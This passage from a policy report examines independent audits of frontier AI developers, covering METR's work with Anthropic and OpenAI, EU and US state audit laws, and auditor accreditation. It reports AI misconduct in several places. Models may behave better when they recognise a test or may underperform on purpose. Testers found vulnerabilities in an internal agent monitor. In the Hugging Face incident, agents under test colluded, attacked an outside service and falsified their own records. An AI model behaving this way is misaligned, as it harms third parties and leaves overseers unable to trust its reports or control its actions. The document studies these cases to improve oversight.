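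METR had much more access for those November publications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use unless crossing it leads to action, so a reader would next want to know whether Anthropic agreed and what it did in response.

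Outsiders will find that hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know there is a disagreement, but have to rely largely on METR's judgement of how serious it is.

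Over the year, Anthropic gave METR more access, corrected at least one important fact and improved its arguments. It is less clear how much METR's advice changed Anthropic's tests and safeguards. The March review listed the objections that Anthropic's revisions had resolved, but did not go through the previous October's recommendations one by one. Some recommendations would be easy to track. In March, for example, METR suggested that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Anthropic could publish the current figure each quarter, and METR could check it.

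Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a safeguard that is already in use. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports that testers from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. A working safeguard can later fail. The August commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. Important safeguards need repeated checks because one successful recheck would not catch a failure that began the following month.

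### The condition on follow-through

The developer must respond to every recommendation, and someone outside the company must be able to find out whether it did what it promised and whether those actions worked.

The assessor should rank its recommendations by importance before the developer sees them. The developer should then publish its responses by an agreed date, perhaps within 60 days, and give an owner, a deadline and a measure of success for each recommendation it accepts. Progress reports should begin with the most important unfinished items, so that readers don't overlook them when the completion rate is high. If publishing a recommendation would reveal a dangerous weakness, the developer can keep the details private until it has fixed the weakness, but the assessor should say publicly that the recommendation exists and whether it is still open.

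The assessor, or another outsider, should decide when an item is complete. The original contract should set the date and budget for a recheck, because a developer left to commission one later could choose a friendlier assessor or none at all. The contract should also let the assessor say publicly whether the developer changed its tests and safeguards in response to the advice, or only its report. People harmed by the system should help decide on the remedy, and the assessor should later ask them whether they received it.

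A developer that wants to withdraw a commitment should announce it before the change takes effect, give its reasons and publish its assessment of the likely consequences. The assessor should have time to comment, and the public record should then list the commitment as withdrawn. In an emergency the developer may have to act first, but it should publish the same information within days. Without a law or a binding contract, the developer can refuse to do any of this, so the assessor should be free to report which recommendations went unanswered.

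## What legal requirements can add

A contract can require a developer to respond to an assessor's recommendations, but only if the developer signs it. A developer that dislikes the terms can look for a more lenient assessor or skip the audit. The main argument for legal requirements is that stricter contracts will therefore mostly bind the companies that need them least, and only a government can bind the rest.

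### Seven Australian inquiries

Kemp and colleagues compared their seven company-commissioned inquiries with seven that Australian state and territory governments had set up since 2006. Two of the government inquiries were about mining's effects on water, two about fracking, and one each about a mine fire, nuclear power and insecure work. As in the company cases, people disagreed about the facts and many had lost patience.

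| | Company-commissioned | Government-commissioned |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No fully transparent process in any of the seven | The government chose the members, and usually published their expertise or its reasons |
| Powers | Relied on the company's cooperation | Could have legal powers to investigate; the law protected the independence of at least four |
| Public submissions | No open call that the researchers could find | Open to the public in all seven |
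| Hearings | Interviews, meetings and focus groups | Five held hearings, and a sixth held public meetings |
| Acceptance | Critics disputed the independence of several | Most people accepted the process as credible, though some rejected the findings |

The governments had a stake in the findings. Victoria's inquiry into the 45-day fire at the Hazelwood mine examined the response of the state's own agencies as well as the mine's operator, and the Premier's department paid the panel. But the panel announced at the start how it would weigh evidence. It delivered thousands of flyers, received 660 submissions and held three weeks of public hearings. The government promised to carry out and fund every recommendation. Community representatives praised the process.

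The Northern Territory's fracking inquiry held 151 hearings and 52 community forums, invited comments on its draft report and published audio summaries in nine indigenous languages. In Western Australia, the panel extended the submission period by four months after people asked for more time.

Most of these steps don't need legislation. A panel appointed by a mining company can invite submissions, publish them and let everyone comment on a draft. But it can't compel witnesses to hand over documents, and no statute protects it from the company that created it.

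The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from public authority. Kemp and colleagues did not compare budgets but think the government inquiries very probably had more resources. Australia also has stronger institutions than most of the places where companies set up their inquiries. The researchers don't recommend copying the government model wholesale, partly because public hearings may not suit some disputes. At Marlin, even meetings about whether to take part led to threats.

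Governments can also ignore the findings of inquiries they commission. South Australia only partly supported the findings of its royal commission on nuclear power. Kemp and colleagues cite scholarly criticism that Australian inquiries record harm and provide a basis for later debate, but do not necessarily lead to change. In the two fracking cases, the governments relaxed their moratoriums after the inquiries reported. Nothing suggests that they shaped the findings, but governments, like companies, can want a particular answer.

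### The EU's compulsory platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what an AI audit law might look like, because it requires companies to buy audits from private firms. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to data and premises, answer its questions and not unduly influence it.

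The Act also restricts the auditor's business with the platform:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must justify doing so and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The platform must publish the audit and its own response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get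 the complete reports and the reasons for the removals.

These rules would have made a large difference in a case like Meta's India assessment. Meta was allowed to publish four pages it had written itself and leave out the recommendations. Under the Act, a platform has to publish the auditor's report and respond to its recommendations, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches of the Act.

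The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and the platforms have had to commission new audits every year since. Large accounting firms did much of the early work. Several platforms received a negative opinion on at least one obligation, so auditors will sometimes publicly fail a client whose fees they depend on. This is encouraging, but we don't know how many problems the auditors missed or described too gently, because nobody has repeated a random sample of the audits.

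Auditors can fairly easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but they will find it much harder to judge whether its measures against risks to elections or public health are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. An auditor without an agreed benchmark may fall back on the platform's own definition of success. In the first round of audits, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. This caution left readers without an opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

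The Act's largest weakness is that each platform still chooses its auditor. A ten-year limit does little to stop an auditor from worrying about next year's contract, and the old system in Gujarat failed even with a three-year limit. The ban on selling other services covers only work related to the audit, so a firm could still hope to sell the platform tax advice. However, the Commission can investigate a platform without relying on the auditors, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

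### What the law asks of AI developers

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to use outsiders. The expectation that they will comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the Act's duties with fines.

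Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they fail to find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk.

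Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating every test for a trivial update would be wasteful, and a developer can't hire experts who aren't available. But the developer is the first to judge whether each exception applies, so tests that underestimate a model could again leave the model without an outside check.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term exactly. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these terms to their three levels of access, with "best practice" corresponding to black-box access with minimal information. If the Commission shared their reading, a developer could sometimes satisfy the Code while showing evaluators little more than a model's answers.

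#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

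A developer could apparently meet the reporting duty by stating truthfully that no outsiders were involved. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left this requirement out.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. As in California, these developers must report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that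 neither state requires an independent audit.

Both laws could still strengthen a voluntary audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. California's law has much the same requirement. So the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer promises in its framework to have an outside assessor examine every new model before release and then fails to do so. This gives the public a protection that a private contract does not.

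The protection is limited, however. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the duty covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer can also change its framework, and could drop the promise of outside assessment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

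New York's Act also has useful rules on secrecy. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries of these assessments to a new state office, normally every three months. This gives someone outside the company access to the summaries, although they aren't public.

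#### Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Dougherty (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the US AI market. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

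From then on, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

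Requiring audits by law solves the problem of developers that never agree to one, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. It could even make them more likely to do so. Companies that volunteer for an audit often want to impress sceptics and may choose a strict assessor for that reason, whereas those that have to buy one every year may only want to pass.

The audits' scope is also fairly narrow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that they check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore pass even if its danger thresholds were much too high.

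| Rule | Date of effect | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | Outside evaluation by signatories, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A description of how the developer uses third parties, and a statement of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same |
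| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly independent audit |

In late 2026, therefore, no American law yet obliged a frontier developer to have an outside audit.

#### Pending bills and the Paris Call

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Depending on its final wording and timing, the freeze could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Federal audits would be stronger in some respects, but developers could face no audit requirement if the freeze began before the federal system was ready.

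OpenAI has backed another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer can have good reason to want such a law because it would also bind competitors that might otherwise save money by skipping audits. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and a requirement to keep records as events happen. Without such records, an auditor who arrives months later can't easily reconstruct why managers dismissed a warning.

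California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would legally require the embedded assessments that some developers now allow voluntarily.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, by contrast, is voluntary. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The Call may make outside testing more normal, and it can reach companies in countries without an audit law. But each signatory decides when testing is appropriate and cannot be fined for a bad decision.

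### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

A law that requires an independent auditor needs a way to decide who qualifies. One way is accreditation, in which an outside body checks an auditor's skills, methods and conflicts of interest before the auditor starts work. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm qualified to check information security would not automatically qualify to judge biological risks.

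California has begun to build such a system. A law signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also develop procedures for suspending these organizations, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. The criteria will let the organizations accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result.

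Under SB 813, developers can choose whether to hire one of these organizations, but a court that hears a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore want an audit as evidence for its defence. That could make audits more common, but it would also give the developer another reason to prefer a favourable audit.

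A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the law bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. The June 2026 version of the bill, posted by the news organisation CalMatters, also banned auditors from negotiating for a job with the company they were auditing and from punishing employees who reported wrongdoing. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

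Accreditation alone is a weak protection, so someone also has to check completed audits. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely had the evidence to tell which ones were false.

#### The accounting model

Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints the board's members and must approve its rules and budget. Listed companies and securities brokers fund the board through compulsory fees.

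The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues hope this would combine public legitimacy with the speed of a private body.

If such a body inspected one audit in ten, its staff could read the auditor's notes and drafts, ask why a serious finding was missing from the final report, and repeat some of the tests. An auditor whose client asked for gentler wording could also cite the possibility of an inspection as a reason to refuse.

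An inspector can do this only if the auditor has kept its working papers and the developer lets the inspector see confidential material. A voluntary accreditation body could ask for both, but the developer could refuse, and the auditor could give up its accreditation and keep auditing. Legal powers would add most here, because an inspection has little value if those being inspected can decline it.

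### Objections to legal audits

One objection to requiring audits is that too few people are qualified to do them. California's lawmakers thought so when they considered delaying audits until 2030, and Illinois has delayed them until 2028. The small number of developers limits how many auditors are needed. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each needed 20 auditors for three months a year, the work would amount to 50 full-time jobs. But the auditors would need rare skills that developers also want, and developers can usually pay more. Weak firms will do the audits if a law takes effect before enough good auditors exist, but if it waits until everyone is ready, there may be too little demand for people to train as auditors. Illinois's delay is a reasonable compromise if auditors and developers use it for practice audits.

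Audits required by law can also turn into box-ticking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. A law that listed today's tests might require auditors to keep running them long after they stopped being useful. The computing threshold in New York's law has a similar weakness, because a developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing power could fall below it.

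Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting the auditor's rights and duties in the statute and leaving the technical methods to a body that can update them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose specific methods and adjust the scope when new issues emerge. Some standardisation is still useful because it lets readers compare audits of different developers.

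Political pressure is harder to prevent. Governments buy AI systems, want their own companies to lead the field and may not welcome a report that delays a popular product. The accounting board has not been free of politics, since new leaders of the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced its chair in 2021 and again in 2025. Fixed terms for an oversight body's leaders and a levy that does not need yearly approval would help, but the legislature can still abolish the body.

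A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees without being bribed, a problem known as capture. Regulators need people who understand the industry, and many of those people have worked in it or hope to. In accounting, staff who moved from the oversight board to the firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The same rule should cover an oversight body's staff, although a long wait would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

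These objections are good reasons to design the law carefully and start with practice audits, but they make a weaker case for relying on contracts alone, because voluntary audits face the same shortage of experts and can be just as superficial.

### What a contract can do, and what needs law

The claim that independence needs public authority is partly right, because a law can make every developer submit to an audit. But the law doesn't make the auditor independent if the developer still chooses it. A voluntary audit would be more independent than the minimum Illinois will require in 2028 if an outside body selected the auditor and the developer paid in advance.

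If the developer is willing, a contract for a single audit can meet most of the conditions in the earlier sections. It can fix the full fee in advance and let the assessor add questions. It can guarantee the assessor time, documents, private interviews with staff, and the final say over the text and the publication date. It can set the rules for redactions and require the developer to pay for a later recheck.

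A contract can be stricter than those most developers have accepted so far. The developer could deposit the money for the recheck with a third party at the start, so that cancelling wouldn't save it any money. The contract could also give an outside organisation the right to enforce the promise to publish. An organisation that needs nothing from the developer may be more willing to sue than an assessor that is reluctant to risk its access.

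Several things need law, or at least something close to it:

- **Participation.** Only a law can reach a developer that refuses every audit, or stop one from leaving after a bad draft and never returning.
- **Choice of auditor across the industry.** One developer can give up its choice voluntarily, but its competitors can keep theirs. A regulator could assign auditors to all of them, as Gujarat's now does.
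- **Evidence from unwilling people.** A contract with the developer doesn't oblige its former staff, customers or suppliers to answer questions. A law can do so, and can protect employees who speak from retaliation.
- **Records.** An assessor can ask for good records once it has the job. A law can require developers to keep them before anyone knows that there will be an audit.
- **Sanctions.** A regulator can fine a developer that hides evidence and bar a dishonest auditor from the whole market. An unhappy client can only hire someone else.
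- **Remedy.** People whom an AI system has harmed are not usually parties to the audit contract, so they need legal rights of their own to claim compensation.

The condition that a developer should wait for the findings before it acts falls between the two. A developer can promise to delay a release until the auditor reports, and if that promise is in its published framework, New York can penalise the developer for breaking it. But the penalty may be far smaller than the profit from releasing a model a month early. To make the wait reliable, lawmakers need to let a regulator block the release. They also need to set a deadline for the auditor, so that a slow audit doesn't delay the release indefinitely.

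## Judging an AI audit against the conditions

A contract or a law can impose the conditions for an independent audit, but someone still has to judge whether a particular audit met them. Most of the conditions come from experience with mines and platforms, and AI differs from both in ways that change what the conditions require.

### What carries over from mines and platforms

Clients control access in AI audits almost as much as they do in human rights assessments. A mining company decides who may enter the site, and an AI developer decides who may see its unreleased models and internal records. The main exception is a model whose files the developer has released, because anyone can download and test it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR reports from March 2023 to April 2025. METR produced seven in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced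 the other two, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, without DeepSeek's involvement.

The same list shows how often developers rehire the same evaluators. An evaluator that loses a frontier developer has few other potential clients, unlike a consultancy that loses a mining company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with a developer, but the shortage of qualified evaluators makes this difficult.

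Like the mining companies, developers also want a good reputation. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts." A developer that invites outsiders anyway may want to find its own mistakes, to reassure customers, or both. Outsiders can rarely tell which, so the conditions need to work whatever the motive.

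### What does not carry over

**Harms that have not happened.** An assessor at a mine can sample a polluted river and talk to the people who drink from it. The worst harms that AI audits address have not happened, so auditors must rely on tests and on arguments about what might go wrong. The condition on timing is therefore stricter, because no later inquiry could repair a catastrophe. Evidence and follow-through are also harder to check, since nobody can count the disasters that a safeguard prevented. The difference is one of degree, because AI has already harmed people and companies, and assessments of planned mines also depend on predictions.

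The people of Sipacapa could vote on the Marlin mine, but no group can speak for everyone a widely used model might harm. The conditions can therefore demand less in the way of long visits and meetings with residents, but they must require the assessor to invite the public to suggest questions, because it can't turn to a few community leaders. If a system has harmed identifiable people or organisations, the assessor should consult them as it would at a mine.

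The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should make clear what a test is for and what kind of use it represents. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the Canadian proposal as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold details that are dangerous to publish, such as test data on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. They would also withhold test questions, because a later model trained on them could score well without having the ability being tested. Assessors can therefore properly leave more out of a published AI audit than out of a human rights assessment, but they face a stricter condition on explaining redactions, because readers have to take more on trust.

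AI systems can change within weeks, so findings about them expire sooner, and the rule that each finding needs a date and a version is stricter than it would be for a mine. The rule is also harder to check than it sounds. In July 2026, the ten government institutes behind the joint testing exercises published guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that two providers can run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Faults in the setup can also weaken a model in ways that an average score doesn't reveal. An evaluator could therefore report the correct version number and still have tested something weaker than what customers use.

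**Models that may behave differently under test.** An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, as METR warned Anthropic. The managers of a polluting plant might do the same when they expect an inspector, which is why the second teams in Gujarat arrived unannounced. The International Network tells evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but adds that a model may recognise one without mentioning it. This makes the condition on evidence stricter, because the evaluator needs the model's raw reasoning as well as its answers, and harder to check, because even the reasoning may not show whether the model recognised the test.

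METR faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. The checklist was a sensible addition, but it relies partly on the developer's word, and an audit is supposed to reduce the need for that.

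The comparison with mines and platforms is therefore most useful for understanding the relationship between client and assessor. It helps much less in deciding whether a system is dangerous, and AI auditors will have to develop methods for that themselves.

### The conditions and how to check them

Someone judging an audit can ask for the documents in the middle column and look for the warning signs on the right.

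| Condition | Document that would prove it | Sign that it was not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection:** a body the developer doesn't control chooses the assessor | The body's published criteria and its reasons for the choice | The developer helped to choose, as Goldcorp's executive did at Marlin |
| **Fee:** payment doesn't depend on the findings, and readers know what the assessor receives | The payment terms, with the value of any free credits | Money falls due after the developer has seen the draft |
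| **Future access:** the developer can't punish findings by ending access or withholding work | A signed commitment covering several models | The developer renews access one project at a time |
| **Questions:** the assessor can add a relevant question without permission | The contract, and a log of proposed questions and the answers | The assessor had to drop a question because the developer objected |
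| **Exclusions:** readers can see what the assessor didn't examine and why | A list beside the main conclusion | An obvious subject is missing without explanation, like alleged bias in Meta's India assessment |
| **Timing:** the assessor starts before a named decision, and the developer waits for the findings | A dated notice naming the decision, and records of when the developer acted | The developer released the model first |
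| **Evidence:** the assessor sees what would disprove the claim if it were false | The assessor's requests, with the developer's replies | "No evidence found", with no account of where the assessor looked |
| **Expiry:** each finding has a date, a system version and the changes that would end it | The report, and the developer's notices of later changes | The developer cites a finding about a system it has since replaced |
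| **Text and date:** the assessor decides what the report concludes and when it appears | The publication clause in the contract | Only the company's own summary appears, as with Meta's India assessment |
| **Changes:** readers can learn what the developer asked to alter or remove, and who left | A list of redactions, and an opinion from someone who compared the drafts | Participants can leave unseen, as in METR's Frontier Risk Report |
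| **Follow-through:** the developer answers every recommendation, and an outsider checks the results | The developer's published answers and the assessor's recheck | The developer reports a completion rate but no outcomes |

A contract shows only what the rules were. An assessor may have had the right to add questions but been too cautious to use it, so the table also includes a request for the log.

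Adding up the rows would be a poor way to judge an audit. Which failures matter depends on what the audit found, because clients normally press for favourable reports. Suppose 100 of 200 AI systems have a serious flaw. An independent assessor detects the flaw in 90 of them and never reports one that isn't there. It gives favourable reports to the 100 sound systems and 10 flawed ones, so about 9% of its favourable reports are wrong. A dependent assessor detects the same flaws but softens half of its critical reports into favourable ones. It approves the 100 sound systems and 55 flawed ones, so about 35% of its favourable reports are wrong.

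In this invented example, every critical report is correct, whoever wrote it. Real assessors also raise false alarms, and one that competes for attention might exaggerate. Still, a reader can usually trust a dependent assessor's critical findings more than its favorable ones.

### What two existing documents leave out

The closest thing to a general standard for this work is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and version 1 is dated 4 December 2025 (cited in Kalkar and colleagues). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, and notes that METR staff contributed. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce. Evaluators know best what they need to do the job, but a standard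 they write for themselves may pay less attention to what outsiders need to judge them.

Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1's requirements. Evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. They also need control over the evaluation's scope and methods and over how they present the results. These requirements correspond to several rows of the table, especially those on questions, evidence and the report's text. AEF-1 is more specific than the table about computing power. An evaluator with excellent access but too little computing power might run each test only once.

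However, Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 takes for granted an evaluator that already has enough access to be worth assessing. They would also ask whether the evaluator can:

- choose what to evaluate without the provider's approval
- publish without restriction
- continue from one model to the next
- try hard to make the system fail without risking its access

An evaluator could meet AEF-1 one month and lose its access the next because of what it wrote. Neither summary of AEF-1 mentions who selects the evaluator or whether the developer acts on the findings.

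The International Network's guidance explains how outside evaluators should run automated tests of what a model can do, from defining the ability they want to measure to finding faults in the results. Its most useful advice for independence is to use one set of questions for tuning, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance, and another for the final score. If evaluators used the same questions for both, they could keep adjusting the test until it gave the result they or their client wanted. With 200 questions, for example, they might use four for first experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the score.

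The guidance also calls for evaluators to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample, keep full records and document the settings they tried and rejected. It recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the plan before collecting data. These steps would help a second team detect a rigged test.

The network deliberately excluded tests of safeguards, AI agents and how models tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. The guidance therefore wouldn't have covered the behaviour at issue in the Hugging Face incident. It also has no rules on who pays the evaluator, what the company may change in a draft or what must happen after publication. That is reasonable for a manual on measurement, but a developer shouldn't present compliance with it as proof of independence, because an evaluation could satisfy both documents even if the developer picked a lenient assessor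 and ignored the findings.

### METR's Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest AI counterpart to a mining company's inquiry after an incident. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

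#### Request, payment and questions

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation. METR thanks OpenAI for bringing it in but does not say which of them approached the other first. Whoever did, the investigation needed OpenAI's consent, and no outside body chose the investigators. Two came from METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR.

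OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. That is a large sum for six days on site, but METR used the models to process the evidence and disclosed the amount on the report's second page.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six closely matched questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question because some agents had received impossible tasks, but its answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

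The terms left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period of the investigation as 26 June to 13 July and gave METR its reasons for both dates. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But the investigation didn't cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has described. As with BSR's work on Facebook in Myanmar, the remit left out much of what a reader would want to know about the company's responsibility.

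#### Time and evidence

On the first of their three visits to OpenAI, the investigators started with about 80 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. On the second visit, they checked whether this set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their records. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

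METR reported the gap in its draft, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller set of records, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to their likely authors.

The extra records changed the findings. On the third visit, METR learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. It found clear evidence in at least 96 of them, all in small experiments. METR also had more time by then, so the change may not be due to access alone. But it gives assessors good reason to test whether the material from their clients is complete.

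METR still depended on OpenAI. It could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. It could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and says they were forthcoming.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and it made errors that METR took some time to notice. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Another developer's model could have checked a sample. If OpenAI didn't want the records to leave its premises, it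 could have run a freely downloadable model there.

#### OpenAI's review and publication

METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR wrote part of its first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent METR the document the next morning. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer can damage an evaluator's independence or credibility by having too much control over the evaluator's notes. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered the document, but an assessor is in a stronger position if it can take its notes away under agreed security rules.

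OpenAI commented on several drafts during August. METR corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version and had METR paraphrase others, to protect intellectual property. The published report marks many of the redactions and opens with the same kind of redaction statement as the Frontier Risk Report.

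In a footnote, METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement while it wrote, edited and negotiated redactions. METR described the same pressure in the earlier report, and it stands by its conclusions in both.

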